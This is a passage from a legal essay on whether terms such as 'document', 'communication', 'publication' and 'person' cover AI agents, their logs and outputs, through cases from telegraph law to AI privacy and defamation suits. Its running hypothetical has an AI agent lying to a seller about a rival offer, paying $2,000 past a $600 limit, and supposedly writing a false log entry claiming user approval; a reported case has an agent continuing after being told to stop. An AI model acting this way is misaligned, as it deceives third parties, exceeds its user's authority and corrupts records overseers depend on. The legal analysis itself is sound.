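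The Court of Appeal reversed Lightman's decision in 2000. In *Victor Chandler International v Commissioners of Customs and Excise and another*, Lord Justice Chadwick thought Lightman was wrong to distinguish sending information from sending a document, because a sender who transmits impulses that another system can store and read creates a document on the recipient's database. Maitland Chambers' summary, *Victor Chandler International Ltd v (1) Customs & Excise Commissioners*, gives a different reason. It says the court accepted that the plan did not involve distributing a document in the normal sense, but held that an always-speaking provision covered the plan because it was the kind of harm the provision was aimed at.

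Chadwick's reasoning is easier to defend, because it keeps the idea of a stored record and only redescribes what happens when someone sends one. It also applies directly to an email from an AI agent. The other reason relies on the statute's purpose to extend a criminal offence beyond the ordinary meaning of its words, which Holmes refused to do in *McBoyle*. This case was less serious than *McBoyle*, though, since the bookmaker had asked first and nobody faced prison.

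### A password and a fish

Robert Schifreen and Stephen Gold used other people's identification numbers and passwords to get into Prestel, an information service that British Telecom ran over telephone lines. Hacking was not yet a crime in England, so prosecutors charged them with forgery. The Forgery and Counterfeiting Act 1981 made it an offence to make a "false instrument", and its definition of "instrument" included any disc, tape or other device on or in which information is "recorded or stored" by electronic means. The prosecution argued that the hackers had made an instrument out of the part of Prestel's memory that held a password while the computer checked it. A jury convicted them in 1986, but the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions a year later.

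In *Regina -v- Stephen William Gold, and Robert Jonathan Schifreen* (1988), the House of Lords agreed with the Court of Appeal. Lord Brandon held that to record or store information is to keep it for an appreciable time so that someone can retrieve it later. Prestel retained each password only momentarily before erasing it. The Court of Appeal had also noted that the prosecution's theory was circular. The Act covered tricking a machine, but the hackers had supposedly tricked the same part of the computer that they had supposedly forged.

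The definition was only three years old when the hacking began, and it expressly mentioned electronic means. This broad drafting did not help the prosecution, because the hackers' real wrong was getting into the system, which has little to do with forgery. A member of Parliament asked the government whether it would amend the definition of "instrument" to cover hacking (Hansard, 1987), but Parliament eventually created new offences instead. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended them in October 1989, and a backbencher, Michael Colvin, introduced a bill based on its report, which became the Computer Misuse Act in June 1990. The Act made unauthorised access to a computer an offence in itself, with separate offences for access with intent to commit a further crime and for unauthorised modification of a computer's contents. This described the wrong much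 better than an enlarged "instrument" would have, but it came more than two years after the Lords' ruling, whereas the German parliament had acted on electricity theft within about a year.

*Yates v. United States* (2015) concerned a different part of the definition. A fisheries officer had found 72 undersized red grouper on John Yates's boat in the Gulf of Mexico and told him to bring them to port. Yates had a crew member throw them overboard. Prosecutors charged him under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron accounting scandal. The Act sets a prison term of up to 20 years for knowingly destroying, falsifying or making a false entry in "any record, document, or tangible object" to impede a federal investigation.

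The US Supreme Court reversed the conviction by five votes to four, although a fish is a tangible object in the ordinary sense. Justice Ginsburg, writing for four of the five, interpreted "tangible object" in light of the accompanying words "record" and "document" and limited it to objects used to record or preserve information, such as a hard drive. She added that the rule of lenity would resolve any remaining doubt in the defendant's favor. Justice Alito, the fifth vote, relied partly on the statute's verbs, which include making a false entry, something that cannot be done to a fish. Justice Kagan wrote for the dissenters that the words were plain and that Congress had wanted to punish the destruction of any physical evidence.

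Both refusals are consistent with defining a document by its function, as a lasting record of information. The computer did not keep the password, and nobody had recorded anything on the fish. A saved log of an AI agent's actions is such a record, so neither case would exclude it.

### Definitions that name the function

Legislation now often uses the functional definition. The UK's Civil Evidence Act 1968 listed maps, photographs, discs, tapes and films alongside documents in writing. The Civil Evidence Act 1995 replaced the list with "anything in which information of any description is recorded". The current English disclosure rules use the same definition, and *Marlton v Tectronix UK Holdings* (2003) confirmed that it covers a company's database.

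The American federal civil rules had treated "data compilations" as documents since 1970, but by 2006 the rule-makers found it hard to fit constantly changing databases into the traditional idea of a document. They added "electronically stored information" alongside "documents" and deliberately did not define it precisely, because the technology was changing so fast. Both the English and the American wording still require information to have been recorded or stored, so *Gold*'s question about duration can arise under either.

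The definition of "writing" has changed less. The UK's Interpretation Act 1978 defines it to include typing, printing and other ways of representing words "in a visible form", so a tape recording is a document but not writing. The Law Commission advised in 2001 that emails qualify, because people read them on a screen, but that automated data messages between two companies' computers do not, because nobody is meant to read them. Messages between two AI agents that negotiate in plain English fall between these cases, because anyone could display them on a screen but perhaps nobody ever intended to.

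### The records of an AI agent

An AI agent can leave behind the prompts it received, logs of its actions, notes saved as memory for later tasks, and the reasoning the model wrote out before each step. American courts have begun to deal with such records, and hardly anyone has disputed that they are documents.

The largest orders come from the copyright litigation against OpenAI. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025) reports that in May 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted. In January 2026, Judge Sidney Stein upheld an order to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations, which he called "documents" in a passage quoted in MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's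 Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that an order in March 2026 covered 88 million output logs and parts of the journal of OpenAI's president.

The same court refused to make the *New York Times* hand over logs of its own AI use. Susskind (2026), in *Discoverability of AI Data*, explains that the court found the logs irrelevant to the central issue and the burden disproportionate, since checking more than 80,000 entries for privileged material would have cost over $1 million. A company might raise the same objections to producing paper records.

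Privilege has divided the courts more. Rakoff (2026), in *United States of America -v- Bradley Heppner*, ruled on about 31 documents recording a fraud defendant's exchanges with Anthropic's Claude about his defence. He called them "the AI Documents" and held that prosecutors could read them because Claude was not a lawyer, its privacy policy allowed Anthropic to pass on what users typed, and the defendant's lawyers had not told him to use it. Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call the ruling flawed and argue that under it a defendant would lose the privilege by using an AI translator. Several civil courts have protected similar material as preparation for litigation, according to Baker Donelson's *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?*. One of them reasoned that AI programs are "tools, not persons", so typing into one discloses nothing to an opponent.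 The disagreement is about confidentiality and the role of lawyers, and it presupposes that the chats are documents.

Saved prompts are just as easy to classify. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) describes a pollution suit over a fuel terminal in Connecticut, in which an expert's team used a model to select the documents she would read. In November 2026 a federal judge held that the prompts were part of the basis for her opinions and that her side had to disclose them. The team had not kept a complete record, and the missing prompts cannot be produced however broadly "document" is defined.

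An AI agent's saved memory is much like the database in *Derby v Weldon*, which makes it easier for a court to examine than a human assistant's memory. Lightman observed that a person cannot be a document, however much information he holds, so the only way to learn what a human assistant remembers is to question him.

An agent's written reasoning may be its most valuable record. K&L Gates' *Preserving AI Generated ESI in Anticipation of Litigation* (2026) suggests that AI records may reveal decision-making that final documents do not, so a court may be more willing to find that losing them harmed the other side. *Gold* becomes relevant if the software discards the reasoning when a task ends. The reasoning probably satisfies Lord Brandon's test while the task is running, because the model may reread it at later steps over several hours. The numbers the model computes internally to produce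 a single word last a fraction of a second, so they are closer to Prestel's password.

### Who makes, signs or falsifies

Under the 1981 forgery Act, a "person" commits forgery if he makes a false instrument and intends someone to accept it as genuine. An instrument is false if, for example, it purports to come from someone who did not make it. The invented rival offer in the laptop purchase was a lie but not a forgery, because the message was not presented as coming from anyone else. If the AI agent had also attached a written quotation in a rival shop's name, the quotation would have been a false instrument. If the user had asked for it, he would have made it with software, as a forger might with a word processor. If nobody had asked for it, it would be hard to name a maker, because the Act covers using a false instrument to trick a machine but doesn't cover forgery by a machine. Chadwick's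 point that the sender creates a document does not help much either, since the bookmaker had prepared its own advertisement.

American uniform legislation on electronic transactions defines an electronic signature as a sound, symbol or process that a person executes or adopts with the intent to sign, so the person need not type each signature. In *Neocleous v Rees* (2019), an English court held that a solicitor had signed an email although his email program added his name automatically, because he knew that it would. A user who tells an AI agent to sign orders for him is in much the same position. A user who never expected the agent to sign anything is not, but special rules on contracts concluded by software may still bind him.

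A verb is easier to apply when it describes what a human does with the AI agent. In *Capconvert v. Brown*, a California trade-secrets case, the evidence included "a document, apparently a prompt to an AI agent" (Tushnet 2026, *a bot maybe accessed a former employer's trade secrets*). The court had ordered Benjamin Brown not to use his former employer's information or any bots developed with it. Brown argued that he had told his AI agent to stop and that a background process had kept running. Faegre Drinker's *Defendants' AI Agent's Actions Expose Them to Sanctions* (2026) reports that a magistrate judge rejected the distinction between his conduct and the agent's, and found that he had violated the order. Because the order prohibited Brown from using the bots at all, the judge did not have to treat every step the software took as something Brown had done himself.

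The log of the laptop purchase is a document under the 1995 Act and electronically stored information under the American rules. It may also be the only evidence of what happened. The Court of Appeal observed in *Regina -v- Minors, Regina -v- Harper* (1988) that a computer's memory often holds the only record of a transaction. The log would show the $600 limit, the login, the message about the rival offer and the $2,000 payment. The company that runs the AI agent may hold most of the log, in which case the seller would have to seek it from that company, not the user.

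Suppose the AI agent added a false entry to the log stating that the user had approved the higher price. The log is a "record" under Sarbanes-Oxley, but the offence requires someone who knowingly made the false entry to impede an investigation, and no human knew about it. If an employee of the deployer later found the entry and deleted the log to keep it from federal investigators, the statute would apply just as if he had shredded paper.

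## "Communication", "statement" and "publication"

The message about the rival laptop offer travelled over a network to the seller before it was logged. Wiretapping, evidence and defamation laws deal with such messages through the words "communication", "statement" and "publication". All three kinds of law presuppose a sender and a recipient, but they differ on whether either must be a person.

### Telegraphs and wiretaps

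Britain's Telegraph Act of 1869 gave the Post Office a monopoly on sending telegrams and extended the word "telegraph" to any apparatus for transmitting messages or other communications by electric signals. Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone seven years later, and the Edison Telephone Company of London was soon connecting subscribers without a licence. In *Attorney-General v Edison Telephone Company* (1880), the company argued that its telephones carried the speaker's actual voice, not signals. Mr Justice Stephen held that a telephone was a telegraph and that a conversation over it was a telegram. He accepted that nobody in 1869 had telephones in mind, but thought Parliament's language was wide enough to cover later discoveries about sending information by electricity.

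The US Supreme Court had less guidance from the text in *Olmstead v. United States* (1928). The Fourth Amendment protects "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches and seizures. Federal officers had tapped the telephone lines of Roy Olmstead, a Seattle liquor smuggler during Prohibition. Chief Justice Taft held, for a five-to-four majority, that the officers had not searched anything, because they had only listened and had not entered the defendants' property. He added that Congress could protect telephone calls by statute, and in 1934 Congress restricted wiretapping. The Court abandoned his reading in *Katz v. United States* (1967), in which FBI agents had attached a listening device to the outside of a telephone booth. It held that the amendment protects people, not places, and that listening in was a search.

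### Signals and participants

Congress passed the federal Wiretap Act a year after *Katz* and amended it in 1986 to cover email and other data. With some exceptions, the amended Act defines an "electronic communication" as any transfer of signs, signals, writing, images, sounds, data or intelligence by wire, radio or a similar system. An AI agent's message meets this definition, which does not mention who composes or reads a message.

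The Act's two older categories do require a human. A "wire communication" must contain the human voice at some point on its way, and an "oral communication" must be uttered by a person. If an AI agent with a synthetic voice phones a shop and another AI agent answers, the call is therefore an electronic communication but not a wire communication. The Act's own ban on using illegally intercepted material in court doesn't apply to such a call, because the ban covers only wire and oral communications.

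The Act defines a "user" as a "person or entity" that uses a communication service with the provider's authorisation. It does not define "party", but courts generally treat the sender and the intended recipient as the parties. A private person who is a party to a communication, or has one party's consent, may intercept it unless the purpose is to commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong).

The company that provides an AI agent often receives every message the agent handles. If someone writes to the company's own customer-service agent, the company is the intended recipient and so a party to the communication. If the agent writes to other people for a user, a court could treat the company either as the supplier of the user's tool or as an outsider listening in. Federal courts often need not decide which, because a user who lets an AI agent handle his correspondence has usually consented to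 the company reading it.

Plaintiffs suing Otter.ai, whose software transcribes online meetings, tried to get around such consent by arguing that the company recorded people for a tortious purpose. According to Morrison Foerster's *Wiretapping Theories Reach AI Notetakers*, the alleged torts were intruding on the speakers' privacy and taking their words to train the company's models.

A company that provides the communication service has another defence. *Lisota v. Heartland Dental* (2026) concerned RingCentral, whose telephone service used AI to transcribe and analyse calls to dental clinics. *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026) reports that an Illinois federal court dismissed the claim because the Act exempts what such a provider does in the ordinary course of its business. The court considered the AI analysis essential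 to a product that RingCentral sold as an "AI-powered business communications platform". On that reasoning, a provider can rely on the exemption more easily the more central AI is to its service.

### The capability test in California

Section 631(a) of the California Invasion of Privacy Act, enacted in 1967, punishes anyone who, without the consent of every party, reads or tries to learn "the contents or meaning of any message, report, or communication" in transit (quoted in Mondaq's *The Ninth Circuit Briefly Speaks on CIPA Section 631*). In a 2025 case against the pizza chain Papa John's, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, confirmed that a party cannot eavesdrop on its own conversation. Suppliers of AI software therefore tend to argue that they count as part of the customer who uses it.

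Google made this argument in *Ambriz v. Google* (2025). Its call-centre product talks to callers through a virtual agent, transcribes calls and suggests replies to human staff. The plaintiffs had phoned businesses that used the product but had not agreed to let Google listen. Google compared the product to a tape recorder that one party to a call has switched on. Some earlier courts had accepted similar arguments under an "extension test". According to National Law Review, this test treats a supplier as an extension of its customer if the supplier only captures data and hosts it for the customer to analyse.

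The *Ambriz* court instead applied the capability test from *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023). Under this test, a supplier is a third party if its technology can use the data for the supplier's benefit, "regardless of whether or not it actually did so", according to Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025). The *Javier* court reasoned that another clause of section 631(a) separately punishes the use of what an eavesdropper learns, and that clause would be largely redundant if nobody counted as an eavesdropper until they used the information. The *Ambriz* plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Google could use their calls to improve its AI, so the case went ahead.

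*Taylor v. ConverseNow* (2025) took the test further. Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025) reports that Judge Susan Illston refused to dismiss an eavesdropping claim against the supplier of a voice assistant that takes pizza orders. Although the supplier's own software was holding the conversation, the claim makes sense if the assistant speaks for the restaurant while the supplier has a separate interest in what callers say. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Raising New Questions of Fraud and Privacy Liability* (2026) notes that Illston found such an interest plausible, partly because of the supplier's privacy policy.

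The suit against Otter.ai involves software closer to an AI agent that acts for an individual. Otter's software joins a meeting for one participant, and the others may not have agreed to it. In August 2026, Judge Eumi Lee let the claims about interception and third-party eavesdropping proceed (*Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns*, Mealey's, 2026). She dismissed a claim about unauthorised computer access and found that several plaintiffs had not shown a reasonable expectation of privacy.

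All three California rulings came before the parties had to produce evidence, so they establish only that such claims are plausible. Plaintiffs have done worse at later stages. In *Gutierrez v. Converse* (2025), a customer complained that a software supplier could read her messages to the shoe company's chat service. The Ninth Circuit ruled against her because, as Mayer Brown (2025) explains, her evidence showed at most that the supplier could read the messages, not that it had read them in transit. Judge Bybee, concurring, thought the Act's separate clause on tapping telephone wires did not apply to the internet. In another case that year, a federal court called the Act's language "ill-suited for application to internet communications" and asked the legislature to "speak clearly", according to Inside Class Actions' *California Court Grants Summary Judgment for Defendant* (2025).

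Capability alone may also not be enough to sue in federal court, where a plaintiff must have suffered a concrete harm. In *Thele v. Google* (July 2026), users complained that Google had turned on its Gemini AI in their email by default. The court found no concrete harm because, according to Inside Class Actions, the users had alleged what the AI could do with their data, not what it had done. *The Collapse of Capability Theory* (2025) had predicted that the rules on harm might end the capability test. The Otter.ai ruling, a month after *Thele*, suggests that the test survives where the software has actually recorded someone.

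The form of a definition can determine whether it covers newer technology. Section 632.7, another part of the California Act, restricts the recording of calls between listed kinds of telephone. Daily Journal's *Federal judge limits California call-recording law to traditional phones* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler held that the section does not apply when one party uses an internet calling system, even though the caller might notice no difference. Internet calling was not on the section's list of devices. Stephen, by contrast, could treat a telephone as a telegraph because the definition he applied covered any apparatus with a certain function.

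Lawyers interviewed by the Daily Journal for *Recent rulings narrow reach of CIPA, but broader privacy fight continues* (2026) saw no clear trend in the California cases and expected the courts to stay divided until an appeals court or the legislature steps in.

If courts keep the capability test, many providers of AI agents will count as third parties, because their software runs on their own servers and their terms often let them use customers' data to improve their models. The user's consent would not protect them against a complaint from the person the user was communicating with. A provider would have a better argument that it is merely a tool if its contract and technical design both prevented it from using the data, or if its agent ran entirely on the user's own computer.

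### Messages that no human reads

If the seller also uses an AI agent and the two agents agree on a price while both humans are asleep, the exchange is still an electronic communication under the Wiretap Act, because signals passed between the agents. The parties are presumably the user and the seller, because the software was running on their behalf.

An outsider's software might copy the exchange, again without a human reading it. The Wiretap Act defines interception as acquiring the contents of a communication through a device. In 2013 a federal court in California refused to dismiss a claim that Google had intercepted emails when its software automatically scanned Gmail messages. So the federal Act probably still applies when an outsider leaves the reading to software. The verbs "read" and "learn" in the California statute are harder to apply to software, but software that sorts calls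 by subject and mood comes close to learning what the calls mean. The analytics company Invoca's software allegedly sorted calls this way in a case that Farley and Saladrigas describe.

California's separate rule on confidential communications applies when the circumstances reasonably indicate that a party "desires" to keep the communication among the parties. An AI agent may have no desires that a court would recognise. But because the rule depends on what the circumstances indicate, a court could look at whether the user and seller had set up a private channel, even if neither was thinking about this particular exchange.

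### Machine statements and the hearsay rule

The law of evidence has more trouble when no human produced the words. In American courts, the hearsay rule normally bars a witness from repeating what someone else said outside court to prove that it was true, mainly because the other side cannot cross-examine the absent speaker. The Federal Rules of Evidence define a "statement" as a person's assertion and a "declarant" as the person who made it. Output that a machine generates by itself has no declarant, so it is not hearsay.

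The Ninth Circuit applied this reasoning in *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015). The defendant denied crossing the border from Mexico, and prosecutors showed the jury a Google Earth image with a marker on the American side, labelled with GPS coordinates. The court held that the marker was not hearsay because the program had placed it automatically once someone entered the coordinates. If a person had placed and labelled the marker by hand, it would have been that person's assertion.

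A map program only converts coordinates into a position, but a modern AI model can produce a conclusion about who committed a crime. Law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out that no evidence rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit (abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem*, 2026). If a colleague had told the officer the same thing, the hearsay rule would normally exclude it.

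English criminal law also defines a hearsay statement as one that a person makes, but the Criminal Justice Act 2003 has a separate rule for machines. When the accuracy of a machine's output depends on information from a person, the party relying on the output must prove that the information was accurate. This rule helps when someone types in a wrong figure, but it does little when an AI model invents a fact from correct input.

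In August 2025, the American committee that drafts evidence rules published a proposal to fill the gap with a new Rule 707. The rule would apply when a party offers machine-generated evidence without an expert witness and the same evidence would count as expert opinion if it came from a human. The evidence would then have to meet the reliability standards for experts, which require sufficient data and reliable methods, reliably applied to the facts.

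Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee, writes in his *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) that most commentators thought "machine-generated" was too broad. Some saw no problem to solve yet, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, replied that courts were already seeing such evidence, especially in criminal cases. In May 2026 the committee redrafted the rule to cover only products of "artificial intelligence". The new draft would require notice to the other side and, except in unusual cases, an expert to explain how the system works. The committee then decided not to put the draft forward until it had heard from technical experts.

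The committee scheduled a conference on the draft for October. In November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were moving towards shelving the project. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had estimated in May that any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect.

Bellin would instead extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. Courts would then exclude them by default and admit them under exceptions like those for human statements. Furman's report calls the hearsay rule a poor fit because its remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. But the same fact could equally support Bellin, since courts exclude absent humans' statements precisely because nobody can cross-examine them. His proposal would also cover everyday assertions that Rule 707 would miss because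 making them takes no expertise.

### Whose words an AI publishes

In defamation law, "publication" means conveying a damaging statement to at least one person other than the one it is about. A newspaper publishes the articles it prints, while a telephone company does not publish its customers' calls. Search engine companies have argued that they are like telephone companies because they only point to what others have written.

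On 28 May 2026 the Munich Regional Court I rejected that argument in a case about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results (26 O 869/26). Two publishing companies complained that the summaries linked them to subscription scams. One summary began "Yes" and stated that a publisher was known for dubious business practices. The first source the summaries cited was a law firm's article that did not mention either company.

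PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* gives the court's reasons for treating the summaries as Google's own content. The AI had written them in its own words and structure. More importantly, none of the linked pages contained the claims, so the companies had no other website operator to sue. The court also thought the internet would remain usable without AI summaries, whereas earlier German rulings had protected search engines because people could not manage without them. The court banned Google from repeating most of the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation.

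The court treated the summaries as Google's words when deciding liability, but gave them less protection as free expression because an algorithm produced them and they expressed nobody's convictions. These positions are compatible if responsibility depends on control of the system and protection for an opinion depends on someone holding it.

Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees the ruling as part of a wider German trend. A Hamburg court had applied similar reasoning to a claim made up by a chatbot, and a case from Hamm may reach the Federal Court of Justice. He concludes that any company that puts a generative system between itself and the public is responsible for the system's output. A preliminary injunction from a court of first instance can't support a conclusion that broad, and So (2026), in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*, reported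 that Google would appeal. The Munich court also stressed that Google alone controlled the algorithms, whereas a developer, a deployer and a user may each control part of what an AI agent writes.

An American court had decided the other way a year earlier in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025). The journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights group. The summary falsely stated that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the group's money. Riehl soon discovered the error and never printed the claim. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia and lost. The judge held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the text as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings about errors and what Riehl already knew. She also found that OpenAI was not at fault and that Walters suffered no damage.

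None of these grounds required finding that a machine's output cannot be a publication. The two courts differed over how readers treat such output. Google had also argued in Munich that people know not to trust AI blindly, but the court replied that a casual reader may take a self-contained answer at face value, especially one without a warning. The remedies differed too. Walters wanted damages, which required him to prove fault, while the publishers wanted an order to stop, which German courts can grant without such proof. The publishers had also already told Google about the errors.

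Publication also requires somebody to receive the statement. In *Al Amoudi v Brisard* (2006), an English judge refused to presume that many people had read an article merely because anyone could open it on the internet. If one AI agent sends a defamatory message to another and no human sees it, the message is certainly an electronic communication but probably has not been published yet. It could be published later if a human opened the log and read it.

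### "Information content provider"

American defendants may have another defence. Under section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, nobody who provides or uses an "interactive computer service" is treated as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". This is why people defamed on a social network usually cannot sue the network. The Act defines an information content provider as any person or entity responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information.

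The developer of an AI model could argue that the information came from other people, because the model learned from their writing and a user's prompt produced the output. This argument is strongest when an AI agent passes on somebody else's text unchanged, such as a customer review, and weak when the model invents a claim found in neither the prompt nor any source. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit held that a website helps develop content if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful, and an invented accusation seems a clear example. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) likewise compares AI summaries to newspaper articles because the summaries rewrite their sources. Justice Gorsuch suggested during a Supreme Court hearing in 2023 that AI-generated content might go beyond what Section 230 protects.

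Section 230 also protects users, which complicates its application to AI agents. Suppose an AI agent writes a defamatory post while doing an innocent task. The user could argue that the developer was the "other" content provider, and the developer could argue that the user was. The words "in whole or in part" allow a court to find that both were content providers, in which case neither is immune for that post. Even without immunity, neither is liable unless the injured person proves fault, and a user who had no reason to expect the post may not have been at fault.

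### The message to the seller

The laptop agent's message about the rival offer is plainly a "communication". If the seller is in California and the provider can use the negotiation to improve its models, she might claim that the provider read her messages without her consent. The Act allows $5,000 in damages for each violation.

The hearsay rule would not stop her from using the message in a lawsuit over the false offer, because she would be using it to prove what she was told, not that the rival offer existed. Even a human buyer's message would be admissible for that purpose. Whether the message shows an intent to deceive her depends on the mental element of her claim.

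The rule matters more for the false log entry recording that the user had approved the higher price. If the deployer's clerk had written the entry, it would be a person's statement, and the deployer would need an exception, such as the one for business records, to use it as proof of approval. Because software wrote it, the deployer would mainly have to show that the log was authentic and that the system normally produced accurate records. The new draft of Rule 707 would probably not help the user exclude the entry, since recording that a customer agreed to a price takes no expertise.

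The invented offer does not defame anyone. If the AI agent had added that the rival shop sold stolen laptops, that statement would have been published when the seller read it, and the shop would have to decide whom to sue. The Munich court's reasoning suggests that the defendant should be whoever controls the system. In Georgia, the shop would probably have to prove that the user, deployer or developer had been careless, and the user could respond that he had only asked for a laptop.

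## "Person", "individual", "inventor" and "author"

The laptop agent's message is a communication and its log is a document, whoever or whatever wrote them. But the seller can sue only a legal person, such as a human being or a company, and AI systems do not qualify. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) report in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that every jurisdiction that has ruled on the matter classes them as objects. Software can still raise hard questions about the word "person", because statutes use it for more than one purpose.

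### Duties, rights and acts

Some statutes use "person" to identify who owes a duty, as the Cabarrus County ordinance does when it forbids any person to damage a park bench. Others use it to identify who holds a right, such as the right to a patent. In still others, a person's act triggers a rule about somebody else. A home insurance policy works this way when it pays out after a burglary, although the burglar has no rights or duties under it. An entity can have one of these roles without the others. A newborn baby, for example, has many rights but no duties.

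Courts start from default definitions. Under the US Dictionary Act, "person" and "whoever", the second of which matters most in computer crime statutes, include corporations, companies, associations, firms, partnerships, societies and joint stock companies, as well as individuals. Under the UK's Interpretation Act 1978, "person" includes "a body of persons corporate or unincorporate". Both definitions use "includes", so neither list is exhaustive, but every item is a human being or a body that human beings form. A court that decides what else a list covers by looking at the items already on it, as the Supreme Court did in *Yates*, would not add software.

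Context can narrow the default meaning of "person". In *Rowland v. California Men's Colony* (1993), an association of prisoners wanted to sue without paying court fees, under a statute that allowed this for a "person" too poor to pay. The Supreme Court held that the statute covered only human beings, partly because an association cannot swear an affidavit. "Individual" is a narrower term that ordinarily means a human being. In *Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority* (2012), the relatives of a man who had died in the custody of Palestinian intelligence officers could not sue the Authority for torture, because the statute made only an "individual" liable.

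Definitions also vary from one body of law to another. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American case law, counts an organisation as a person if it has the legal capacity to possess rights and incur obligations. As Powell explains in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, this leaves out trusts and estates, which the federal rules on electronic payments list as persons. The Restatement's test is also of little help with a new kind of entity, because a judge must already know whether the entity can have rights and obligations to apply it.

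### How the word grew

English judges did not always accept that a company was a "person". The Pharmacy Act 1868 penalised any unqualified person who sold poisons. A London company sold them through a qualified chemist on its staff, and the Pharmaceutical Society sued the company for the penalty. In 1880 the House of Lords held that "person" in this Act meant a human being, since only a human could pass the pharmacy examination, so the penalty did not apply to companies. Ten years later, in *Pharmaceutical Society v Wheeldon*, a court held that an unqualified assistant who sold poison was personally liable, even though someone else owned the business. A human who made a sale could therefore be liable even when the business was not, but if an AI agent made the sale, there might be no such human.

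In *United States v. Brig Malek Adhel* (1844), the US Supreme Court upheld the forfeiture of a ship whose captain had attacked other vessels without its owners' knowledge. Justice Story wrote that the law treated the vessel itself as the offender, whatever its owners had done. Lawsuits against property can also be named after the goods, as in *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828). Alexander and colleagues explain that such names give the casks no legal standing, but let a court decide what happens to goods whose owner is absent or unknown. The House of Lords similarly held in 1997 that a claim against a ship is in reality a claim against its owners.

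The method worked because a ship is valuable and stays put once a court seizes it. A copy of an AI agent is worth little to a creditor, and the deployer can start another within minutes.

In *Mullick v Mullick* (1925), members of a Hindu family in Calcutta took turns worshipping the household deity, and one of them wanted to move the idol to his own house whenever his turn came. The Privy Council, then the final court of appeal for British India, held that a Hindu idol is a "juristic entity" that can sue and be sued, and that its custodian may not treat it as property to be moved as he likes. Because the idol's usual managers were the family members in dispute, the judges sent the case back for the lower court to appoint a disinterested person to represent the idol.

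The closest example to an AI agent is *CFTC v. Ooki DAO* (2023). The founders of a cryptocurrency trading platform had transferred control of it to a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), in which holders of a digital token vote on how the software should run. One founder told users that this would leave regulators with nobody able to comply with their demands. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives trading, sued the DAO itself and delivered the court papers through a help chat box on its website.

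The statute's definition of "person" includes associations, and Judge William Orrick held that the token holders who voted had formed one. He also required the CFTC to serve the two founders, who held tokens. Nobody appeared for the DAO, and the court ordered it to pay $643,542 and shut down its website. Because the defendant was the group of people who voted, not the code that carried out their votes, *Ooki DAO* gives little support to anyone who wants to sue a program.

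### Where it stopped

In 2011 a macaque in Indonesia took several pictures of itself with a camera that the photographer David Slater had left unattended. The animal-rights group PETA sued Slater for copyright infringement on behalf of the macaque, which it identified as Naruto. In *Naruto v. Slater* (2018), the Ninth Circuit held that an animal can sue under a federal statute only if the statute plainly allows it. The Copyright Act does not, and its provisions for passing an author's rights to a "widow" and "children" imply a human author.

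New York law lets a court order the release of any "person" who is unlawfully detained, and the Nonhuman Rights Project sought such an order for Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo. New York's highest court refused in 2022 by five votes to two. The majority accepted that elephants are intelligent but held that the remedy protects the liberty of human beings and that any change was a matter for the legislature. Judge Rowan Wilson wrote in dissent that courts had granted the remedy to enslaved people, wives and children at times when the law denied them full rights.

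An earlier New York decision about a chimpanzee rested instead on the ground that chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties. That argument would be weaker against an AI agent, which can at least read a statute and adjust its behavior. But an AI agent has no obvious interest in liberty for the remedy to protect.

### Did every extension depend on humans?

According to Alexander and colleagues, entities such as companies and sacred idols can be persons only through the will and agency of people who already exist. They contrast these "fictional" persons, which the law creates and can dissolve, with human beings, whom the law merely recognises. The history mostly supports them. Directors act for a company, a manager acts for an idol, and a ship's owners bear the loss when a court takes the ship. The Ooki DAO fits this pattern less well because none of its voters defended it, but they had run the business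 that the CFTC objected to.

However, human helpers are not enough by themselves. PETA and the Nonhuman Rights Project were each willing to act for an animal, and both lost. A company's directors and an idol's manager, by contrast, hold an office that the law already recognised. The sample is also biased, because an entity with no humans behind it has nobody to bring its case to court. Human backing usually accompanied an extension, but the record doesn't establish that courts or legislatures would always require it.

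The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that someone could form an American limited liability company, write an operating agreement that binds it to follow a program's decisions, and then withdraw, leaving the company with no members. The company would be the legal person, and the program would control it. Powell supports the idea but notes that a state legislature could easily amend its company law to prevent it.

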